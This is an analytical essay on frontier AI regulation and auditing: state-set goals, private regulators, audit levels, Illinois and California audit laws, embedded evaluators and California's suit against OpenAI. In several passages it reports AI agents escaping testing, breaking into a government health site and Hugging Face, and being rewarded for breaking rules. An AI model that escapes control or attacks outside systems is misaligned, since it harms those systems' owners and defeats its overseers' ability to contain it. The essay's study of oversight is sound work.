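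*AI in Australia's interests*, from the Prime Minister of Australia, announced national AI standards in July, including a duty on large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply. The safety duties were added to the programme later, after the disclosure that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health site.

Under the plan, the Australian AI Safety Institute would evaluate models and a separate regulator would punish violations, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model behaved harmfully and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This offence would be closer to a state-set goal than a duty to publish a framework is, because a court, not the company, would decide which steps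 were reasonable. However, prosecutors could bring a case only after the harm had occurred.

A parliamentary committee has since filled in some details. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations and was out by 2 December. The committee wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Companies that train their models abroad, as the leading ones do, could meet this requirement through safety institutes in other countries. The committee would also bar regulators from imposing penalties based on information that a company had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, although regulators could still investigate independently. This would encourage companies to report early, but regulators might struggle to prove that they had found the same facts themselves.

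The recommendations don't change the law, and the government hasn't defined "frontier AI company", "serious risk" or "incident". ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons has answered the question Australia left open by proposing that ministers decide which risks society should accept, because ministers answer to parliament. The existing AI Security Institute would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee reached this view after hearing that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.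 Of the official bodies discussed here, the committee comes closest to proposing the British offshore system for AI. But it can't legislate, so it has asked the government for a bill in the next session.

### Washington's accord and the bills in Congress

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much less demanding. It gives no official the job of deciding whether the promised measures are adequate. If the Federal Trade Commission acted against a company for breaching the accord, it would be enforcing the company's own promises, much as California's attorney general can.

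The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would be binding. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill does not require them to pass a test, so the government would learn how dangerous a model was but would need a further law to limit how dangerous it could be.

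ARI writes that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, officials already have some informal, practical power to refuse a model, more than the accord suggests. A published goal would limit the government as well as the companies. Without one, companies can't tell what they have to achieve, and nobody else can tell whether officials were too strict, too lenient or inconsistent.

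### Three proposals for a federal law

Under ARI's blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for company frameworks and raise them at regular intervals. The standards would cover five dangers, including automated AI research and harmful manipulation. Developers would write their own frameworks, with thresholds stated as test results or model behaviour. The regulator would check whether developers followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were good enough. Private firms might later take over some of the compliance checks, but never the judgement of whether a framework is good enough.

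ARI says that if the regulator and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work should stop until they resolve the dispute. The developer would then bear the burden of delay, as in the offshore system. For dangers that the standards hadn't anticipated, senior officials could order an immediate halt. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

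ARI's proposal would only allow the standards to rise. ARI wants to stop companies from weakening their commitments at will, and Anthropic's revisions show why. But research may also show that a requirement was pointless. ARI would let technical requirements loosen as long as the public's margin of safety didn't shrink. The regulator would then have to compare that margin before and after the change. Where evidence is thin, as it is for biological weapons, a cautious regulator might keep a useless requirement because it couldn't prove that removing it was safe.

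OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a similar principle, that governments and not "private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, but it would leave release decisions to developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models by agreement with developers, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block their release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

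That deadline would protect companies from an understaffed agency. It would also let a future government weaken scrutiny of AI just by cutting CAISI's budget. The federal law would replace state laws on the same dangers, whereas ARI would let states be stricter.

OpenAI published its blueprint in June 2026, a month before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The blueprint would have companies report critical incidents "involving deployed models", which already looks too narrow because it might not cover an agent that escaped from a test of an unreleased model. The incident in Australia involved a prototype in training. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like that one, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

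Anthropic has moved further towards state control. In July 2025 it proposed a federal transparency law that would require large developers to publish their frameworks and test results, and make it illegal to lie about following the frameworks. TechCentral reported that by July 2026 its chief executive wanted an agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. The agency would still need a standard for deciding which models were unsafe, set either by Congress or in its own rules.

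### Regulatory markets

Some proposals would leave the state to set goals but have private organisations do most of the regulating. The best-developed is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation doesn't make companies accountable to the public. They propose that governments create a market for regulation.

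The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm. To get a licence to regulate, private organisations must show that their methods can achieve those outcomes. Every AI developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator decides what to require of its clients and how to check on them. The government audits the private regulators and can revoke a regulator's licence if its clients don't achieve the outcomes.

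Competition between private regulators is meant to improve the methods of regulation. One regulator might send experts to question a developer's staff for a month, while another might build software that watches its models continuously. If the software achieved the same outcome at lower cost, developers would choose it, and the regulator that built it would profit. A government agency has less reason to look for better methods, and usually can't pay enough to attract people who could build such software. A private regulator could also get licences in several countries and use one system in all of them.

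The obvious objection is that developers will choose the least demanding regulator. Suppose one regulator charges $5 million and requires three months of testing, while another charges $2 million and finishes in two weeks. A developer racing a competitor has a strong reason to choose the second, and the first must relax its methods or lose clients. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating.

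Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would answer to the government as well as to their clients. If the government found that a cheap regulator's clients were missing the required outcomes, it would withdraw the regulator's licence. The regulator would lose its whole business, and the developers would have to find another regulator quickly. Regulators would therefore have a reason not to be too lenient, and developers would have a reason to avoid any that were.

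This reply works if the government can see the outcomes, which it could for car crashes but probably not for catastrophes. Suppose that each client of a careful regulator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and that each client of a lax regulator has twice that chance. If each regulator has ten clients, the careful one has about a 95% chance of going five years without a disaster, and the lax one has about a 90% chance. The government would most likely see no disasters under either regulator and renew both licences.

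The government could instead judge the regulators by the rate of some more frequent event, such as their clients' filters failing under attack. But then officials have to choose the measure, run the tests and notice when someone is gaming them, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

The way the government pays private regulators could also cause problems. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a model from evolutionary game theory to study such a market. They found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour could backfire, because developers would adjust to how closely regulators looked and regulators would lose the incentive to improve. They recommend rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward if the government finds something they should have caught. A model can't show how real companies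 would behave, and the recommendation again depends on the government being able to find what a private regulator missed.

### Optional certificates and supervised self-regulation

Hadfield and Clark's proposal would require every developer to have a regulator, while Dean Ball, a policy analyst, would make having one optional. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that government license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The government could revoke a private body's licence for ignoring violations.

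The bargain gives companies a reason to join without a new mandate, which may make it easier to pass into law. But the people with the most to lose are those a misused model might injure, who would give up a possible claim against the developer in exchange for standards written by a private body. The bargain is fair to them only if those standards prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. ARI rejects it outright, and under its blueprint, passing an examination never protects a developer from liability.

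A supervised self-regulatory body would instead make membership compulsory and let the industry write the rules. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund. It examines and fines its members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Demis Hassabis's idea for an industry-funded standards body backed by the US government is similar. How demanding such a body would be depends on the supervising agency, because the industry would set its own goals if the agency lacked the knowledge or will to reject weak rules.

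| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the measures? | Who judges? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARI's blueprint** | A federal regulator | The developer | The regulator, with private firms possibly checking compliance later | Penalties or a halt |
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | Congress names the dangers; the developer decides how much risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer, after an evaluation by CAISI and with a yearly compliance audit | Penalties for breaking the law's duties, but no power to block a release |
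| **Anthropic's position in 2026** | Congress or an agency, presumably | The developer, presumably | A federal agency | The agency blocks the model |
| **Regulatory market** | The government | The private regulator and the developer | The private regulator, under government audit | Sanctions for the developer, and loss of licence for a regulator that fails |
| **Ball's private governance** | A licensed private body | The developer | The same private body | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
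| **Supervised self-regulation** | The industry's body, with an agency's approval | The developer, within the body's rules | The body, which the agency can overrule | Fines or expulsion |

### Expertise, speed, capture and small firms

The case for private regulators depends largely on the claim that governments can't hire people who understand frontier AI. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code offer some evidence against this: Britain's AI Security Institute recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly and paying far more than government normally does. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies, so the unit would have at least six officials for each.

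ARI thinks a government agency can build the necessary competence, and would bring in private firms only because the agency may eventually have too many examinations to carry out itself. This seems a better reason to use them than a lack of talent, because a government has to understand a safety argument to supervise the private firm that approves it. If the government is only short of staff, it can check a sample of the firms' work.

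Keeping up with AI progress is a harder problem for state-set goals. The EU code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but models improve so quickly that a numerical limit could be out of date long before the next review. The code partly avoids this by requiring "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice. The requirement can therefore rise without an amendment, and companies can't lower it by all adopting the same mediocre practices. However, this leaves uncertainty about what the code requires at any given moment.

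Private regulators could update their requirements faster than a legislature or agency. But they could loosen those requirements just as fast, so their speed is useful only if someone reviews the changes.

The industry can capture any of these bodies, getting them to serve its interests instead of the public's. Private regulators are especially vulnerable because their clients pay them. ARI would pass the fees through a government fund, rotate examiners, restrict job moves between examiners and developers, and cap the share of income a firm may get from one developer. The cap could be hard to apply in such a small industry. If eight developers each hired one firm to examine them for cyber risk at the same fee, a 25% cap would leave room for only two specialist firms. A looser cap would allow more competition but make each firm more dependent on its largest client.

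Government bodies also have conflicts of interest, as Britain's Department of Energy did before the Piper Alpha disaster. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the department responsible for industry, and the country's prime minister says he is serious about attracting AI investment. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. A regulator outside these departments would have less reason to overlook a problem at a company they were trying to attract.

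The burden on small firms depends largely on the threshold at which the rules apply. If preparing a safety case cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.025% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in revenue, and 10% for one with $100 million. ARI would cover only developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. The code's drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to raise it or add other tests. The code also lets smaller companies send less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

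A high threshold protects startups but is safe only if cheaper models aren't dangerous. ARI acknowledges that cheaper models may eventually match today's most advanced ones as methods improve, and wants the regulator to switch to a definition based on what a model can do. Some small companies would then have to meet the full standard. A government could help by paying for their evaluations, but exempting them would leave people exposed to the same danger as exempting a large company with a similar model.

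## What can an outside auditor establish?

Most of the laws and proposals for frontier AI rely on someone outside the company to check its work. What that person can find out depends on the question they have to answer and how much the company shows them, and who pays them may affect whether they report what they find.

### One clause, two audits

Suppose a company's framework contains the clause "We will test for cyber capability before release." In April, the company gives a new model 50 hacking exercises. The model refuses 30, because the company has trained it to turn down such requests, and solves five of the other 20. The company writes up the result and releases the model in May.

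A compliance auditor would compare the test records with the clause. The company tested the model's cyber capability before release, so it passes. It would also have passed if the model had solved all 50 exercises, because the clause doesn't mention any result that would stop a release.

An adequacy auditor would ask harder questions about the same events.

| Words in the clause | Compliance auditor's question | Adequacy auditor's question |
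|---|---|---|
| "We will test" | Did the company run a test? | Could this test have revealed a dangerous model? |
| "for cyber capability" | Did the exercises involve hacking? | Did they resemble attacks that could do serious harm? |
| "before release" | Did the test come before the release? | Should it have come before the company's own staff used the model? |
| (nothing) | None | Which result should have stopped the release? |

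The 30 refusals would worry the adequacy auditor because they show what the model does for a customer who simply asks, not what it could do for someone who gets past its training. The timing might also be wrong, because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

To answer the question in the last row, an auditor needs a goal from outside the company. Suppose the auditor removes the model's refusals and it solves 25 exercises. The company could reply that it considers 25 acceptable, and an auditor who disagreed would have only their own opinion to offer in response. But if the law required developers to keep their models from helping unskilled people break into hospital networks, the auditor could ask whether those 25 exercises cover the skills needed for such an attack. Auditors could also bring their own standards, but the company could then hire an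 auditor with an easier one.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes the same distinction and argues for the compliance kind. Such reviews are worth having because an auditor could discover that the company ran its test the day after release, or left out the worst results. If the company had promised in the clause to remove the refusals and to withhold any model that solved more than 20 exercises, the auditor would also have found a violation.

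An adequacy auditor can do part of the job without an outside goal by testing whether the company's evidence supports its claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does this for part of Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey about use of the model was little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

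METR's verdict was about the argument, so the model could still have been safe. Reviewing an argument also cannot establish whether a risk is acceptable. If a company argued soundly that its model had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster, a reviewer would have to accept the argument. Only someone with a performance goal to apply could object that the risk is too high.

### What the auditor has to see

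To check the dates in the cyber clause, an auditor needs a few documents. The adequacy questions require much more.

| Access | What it could reveal about the cyber test |
|---|---|
| **Unredacted documents** | The full results, and whether anyone in the company argued for a stricter limit |
| **Staff** | Whether the testers ran out of time, or disagreed with the published summary |
| **The model without its safeguards** | How many exercises it can solve when it doesn't refuse |
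| **Records of internal use** | What the model has done on the company's own systems, and which alarms staff dismissed |
| **Training records and earlier versions** | Whether the model saw the exercises during training, or earned rewards for breaking rules |

The last two rows would have been the most useful at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because testing the finished product wouldn't have revealed the June alarm or the flawed training rewards.

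What an auditor can establish also depends on who selects the records. Suppose a company ran 400 internal tests in a year and its monitoring was off during eight of them. An auditor who examined 40 tests at random would have about a 43% chance of missing all eight. If the company chose the 40, it could leave out all eight.

Even full access can't make tests fully match real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says results vary for more reasons when several models work together. An auditor can therefore be much more confident that a company tested competently and reported the results honestly than that the model is safe.

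### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such audits. It proposes that auditors verify companies' safety and security claims and evaluate the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a reader can have in the findings.

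At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. A company that reached AAL-2 could therefore still be deceiving its auditor.

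The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, not the strictness of the standard. An audit at the highest level could establish beyond serious doubt that a company had run a test, even if the test was useless. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by having auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practices as well as the companies' own policies. Best practices come from outside any one company, but they give little protection if every company tests badly.

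They also think a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as models and the software around them change. Auditors should therefore state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If the company in the example gave its model new hacking tools in June, the April result would expire then, instead of standing for months until the next annual audit.

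*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) considers who should check developers, but only on security. It compares three regimes. In one, the government itself inspects developers and runs test attacks on their defences, while the other two rely on private assessors. The researchers expected the government regime to achieve the highest security. Their judgement is based on case studies and interviews, and it partly reflects a difference in participation, since the government regime would be compulsory and companies could decline to join the other two.

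### The audit that Illinois requires

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an audit. A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The audit covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries on internal use, and the ban on misleading statements.

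The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The law gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. To protect its secrets, the company can require auditors to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" clearly covers documents and probably covers test logs. The clause doesn't mention interviews with staff or a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so an auditor who wanted either might have to argue that it was necessary.

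The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the company's rules. This goes further than matching records to clauses, and could reveal, for example, that the head of testing had no authority to delay a release.

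Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act requires the company to send the redacted copy to state officials, although the National Law Review describes them as receiving full reports. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it.

The company with the weak cyber clause would pass this audit, provided it had been honest. But if its published summary claimed that the model had "shown little hacking ability" without mentioning the 30 refusals, an auditor with the unredacted results could report that statement as misleading. The ban on misleading statements can lead a compliance auditor to examine the quality of a test, but only to the extent that the company has made claims about it, and a cautious company could limit that scrutiny by claiming less.

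Two bills would extend or strengthen the audit requirement. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make independent audits part of a national standard. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Anthropic has backed the Massachusetts bill, and OpenAI has backed a narrower version. A competent evaluator would probably notice the refusals within the first hour of testing.

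### California's registered auditors and recognised verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that determine who may audit AI systems, but neither requires a company to get an audit, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

Under AB 1405, from January 2029, nobody in California may audit the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law unless they have registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not take a job if some interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company under review. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register, and refer the case to the attorney general.

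SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of independent verification organisations. To qualify, an organisation must show that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and can identify suitable metrics and methods. It must then report regularly on its standards and on any funding that could affect its independence. Such a verifier could set the performance goal that the company's framework lacks, but it would be a private body that the company had hired.

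Companies have a reason to hire an outside auditor, because SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer could show the court its audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the court could still rule against the developer. Dean Ball's proposal would go further and protect certified developers from such claims altogether.

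The exact meaning of "relevant" is unclear, and courts will have to decide how much weight an audit deserves. They would be wise to ask whether the auditor found the developer's test good enough, which would be strong evidence of reasonable care, or only confirmed that the developer ran the test it had promised, which would be weak evidence.

Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

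The order also asked experts to consider two larger changes, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). One would place a verifier inside each frontier company to conduct regular audits. The other would have verifiers use standards they consider adequate to check the frameworks and risk assessments that companies file. This would move the choice of standard from the developer to another private organisation.

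The experts' November report instead recommends that the state make that choice, and that independent testing take place throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the proposal for regulatory markets, among the four experts. If the legislature adopts the plan, auditors will have a goal that neither they nor the developer chose.

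### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some auditors already work inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators a place inside the company and access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators with that access could watch training, talk to staff, and study how the company builds and uses its models.

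Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture would therefore not meet the standard a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

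By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, saying that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right that six people will leave most of the company unexamined, but they could investigate one incident thoroughly, which may be a better use of their time than trying to audit the whole company.

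On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations, each with a different task.

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
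- **Transluce** will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training. It hopes to study in 2027 how the results affect decisions about release.
- **Goodfire** will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's task is an adequacy audit of one part of OpenAI's work, since it assesses whether the tests are good enough. But none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Illinois will require that check but not most of what Transluce is doing, so a company could need both audits to learn whether it keeps its commitments and whether those commitments are adequate.

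TheZvi welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the staff's Slack messages, and the first Transluce assessment lasts only six weeks. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But no law required OpenAI to run the pilots, and the evaluators will see source code, training data and unfinished models, which outside testers usually don't see.

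Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much control a company can keep. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI gives Apollo access only for the models, periods and questions that both sides have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because of technical difficulties, but has promised not to withhold it just because it is unfavorable. It also selects the employees Apollo may interview.

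Suppose one of those employees tells Apollo that a manager removed an alarming result from a report. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers would then know that OpenAI had blocked something, but not what it was. This is better than a report that doesn't mention its gaps, and OpenAI's reputation would presumably suffer somewhat each time it refused.

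Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI says it wants to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

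Auditors also learn less from interviews if employees are afraid to talk. In the weeks after the pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, a cautious employee might tell Apollo as little as possible.

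### What happened when auditors no longer answered to their clients

According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The best evidence on how much this kind of pressure matters comes from factories in western India.

The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have their emissions audited every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

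They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the comparison group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For 233 other plants, the researchers changed the rules over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements without warning the auditor.
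- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, many auditors had been reporting emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of what the plant actually emitted. Their reports showed about 7% of plants breaking the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements showed about 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the difference wasn't due to the new system having more honest auditors.

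The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined index, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The drop was modest compared with the change in the reports. It probably also depended on the regulator, because accurate readings give a plant a reason to pollute less only if someone can punish it for bad ones.

Duflo and colleagues changed several rules together, so their results can't show how much each one contributed. The AI schemes have few of them.

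| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat experiment** | Chance | A central fund | Technicians who repeat some measurements |
| **Illinois law** | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | Officials can ask to see the report, with redactions |
| **California's 2026 laws** | The developer, from a register | The developer | The state can investigate and remove an auditor |
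| **California experts' proposals** | Possibly the state | The developer | The state can revoke a licence |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outside body |
| **Brundage and colleagues** | The developer, under standard terms that limit shopping around | Still open; they want alternatives to payment by the developer | A new body that audits the auditors |

Illinois forbids a developer to pay an auditor more for a good result, but an auditor who gets the same fee either way still has an incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again next year. Paying auditors centrally and assigning them without the developer's influence would remove that incentive. Illinois could add both measures fairly easily, along the lines ARI and the California experts have suggested.

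Random assignment would achieve less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because there are so few companies and auditors. If five auditors covered five developers, each auditor could expect to audit every developer again within a few years, and might also hope for other work from them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving between audit firms and AI companies, in either direction. A random draw could also assign biologists to examine a cyber test, so it would have to be limited to auditors with the right skills.

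Repeat measurements are the feature that no AI law has copied, though they may work better for AI than for smoke. A second team could give the same model the same 50 exercises and compare the scores. If one auditor reported five solved and another found 25, someone would have to explain the difference. The method works less well for an adequacy audit, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. Auditors also couldn't be paid for accuracy on that question, because nobody knows the right answer.

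A second team would need the version of the model that the first team tested. The Illinois audit clause requires a developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but it doesn't require the developer to keep the tested version of the model.

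## What leverage do outside parties gain under each arrangement?

An audit report doesn't stop a release by itself. Someone outside the company has to learn what the auditor found, object, and have a way to make the company respond. This leverage has four sources:

- **Information** about what the company did or what its model can do.
- **A standard to appeal to**, meaning a text or test that the company's conduct can fall short of.
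- **A forum that must answer**, such as a court or regulator that can't simply ignore a complaint.
- **A sanction**, such as a fine, damages, an order to stop, or lost business.

State-set performance goals and company-written safety frameworks each give outside parties little leverage on their own. A customer who discovers that a company skipped a test can embarrass the company, but can do little else unless a rule or contract required the test.

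The table's middle column assumes a law like California's SB 53, and the last column assumes a regulator that must accept a developer's safety case.

| | Voluntary framework | Framework made binding by law | State-set goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulators** | Whatever the company agrees to share | Confidential reports, but no say on whether the safeguards are good enough | The company's full argument, and the power to reject it or stop the work |
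| **Attorneys general** | Subpoenas, and lawsuits under general consumer law | The same, plus fines when a company breaks its own framework | The same, plus lawsuits over inadequate safeguards if the law allows them |
| **Injured parties** | A published promise to use as evidence, and damages if they win | The same, plus an argument that breaking the framework broke the law | A public standard that applies whatever the company promised |
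| **Employees** | Inside knowledge, and the option to resign or go public | Legal protection for some reports | A regulator that can act on a report that permitted conduct is unsafe |
| **Campaign groups** | Publicity | A legal duty to cite, but no way to enforce it | A regulator's decision to criticise, and perhaps to challenge in court |
| **Insurers and investors** | Whatever they can negotiate | Published reports, and a small risk of fines to consider | A serious risk of a halt to consider |
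| **Business customers** | Contract terms | Published reports to compare | Proof that a regulator accepted the safety case |

Consumer law, negligence and contract already apply to AI companies, so outside parties have some leverage even under the arrangement in the first column. The largest lawsuit over the events of 2026 relies on law of this general kind.

### How a broken promise becomes a lawsuit

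On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and related incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

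Part of the first claim alleges deception, so the court will have to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Under this law, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular person relied on what it said. A company's promise can therefore have legal consequences even if no law required it.

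An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the California attorney general's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted one violation for each of a million people who read a misleading statement, they would total $5 billion. The total therefore depends much more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. The state also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and take any profits from the alleged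 violations.

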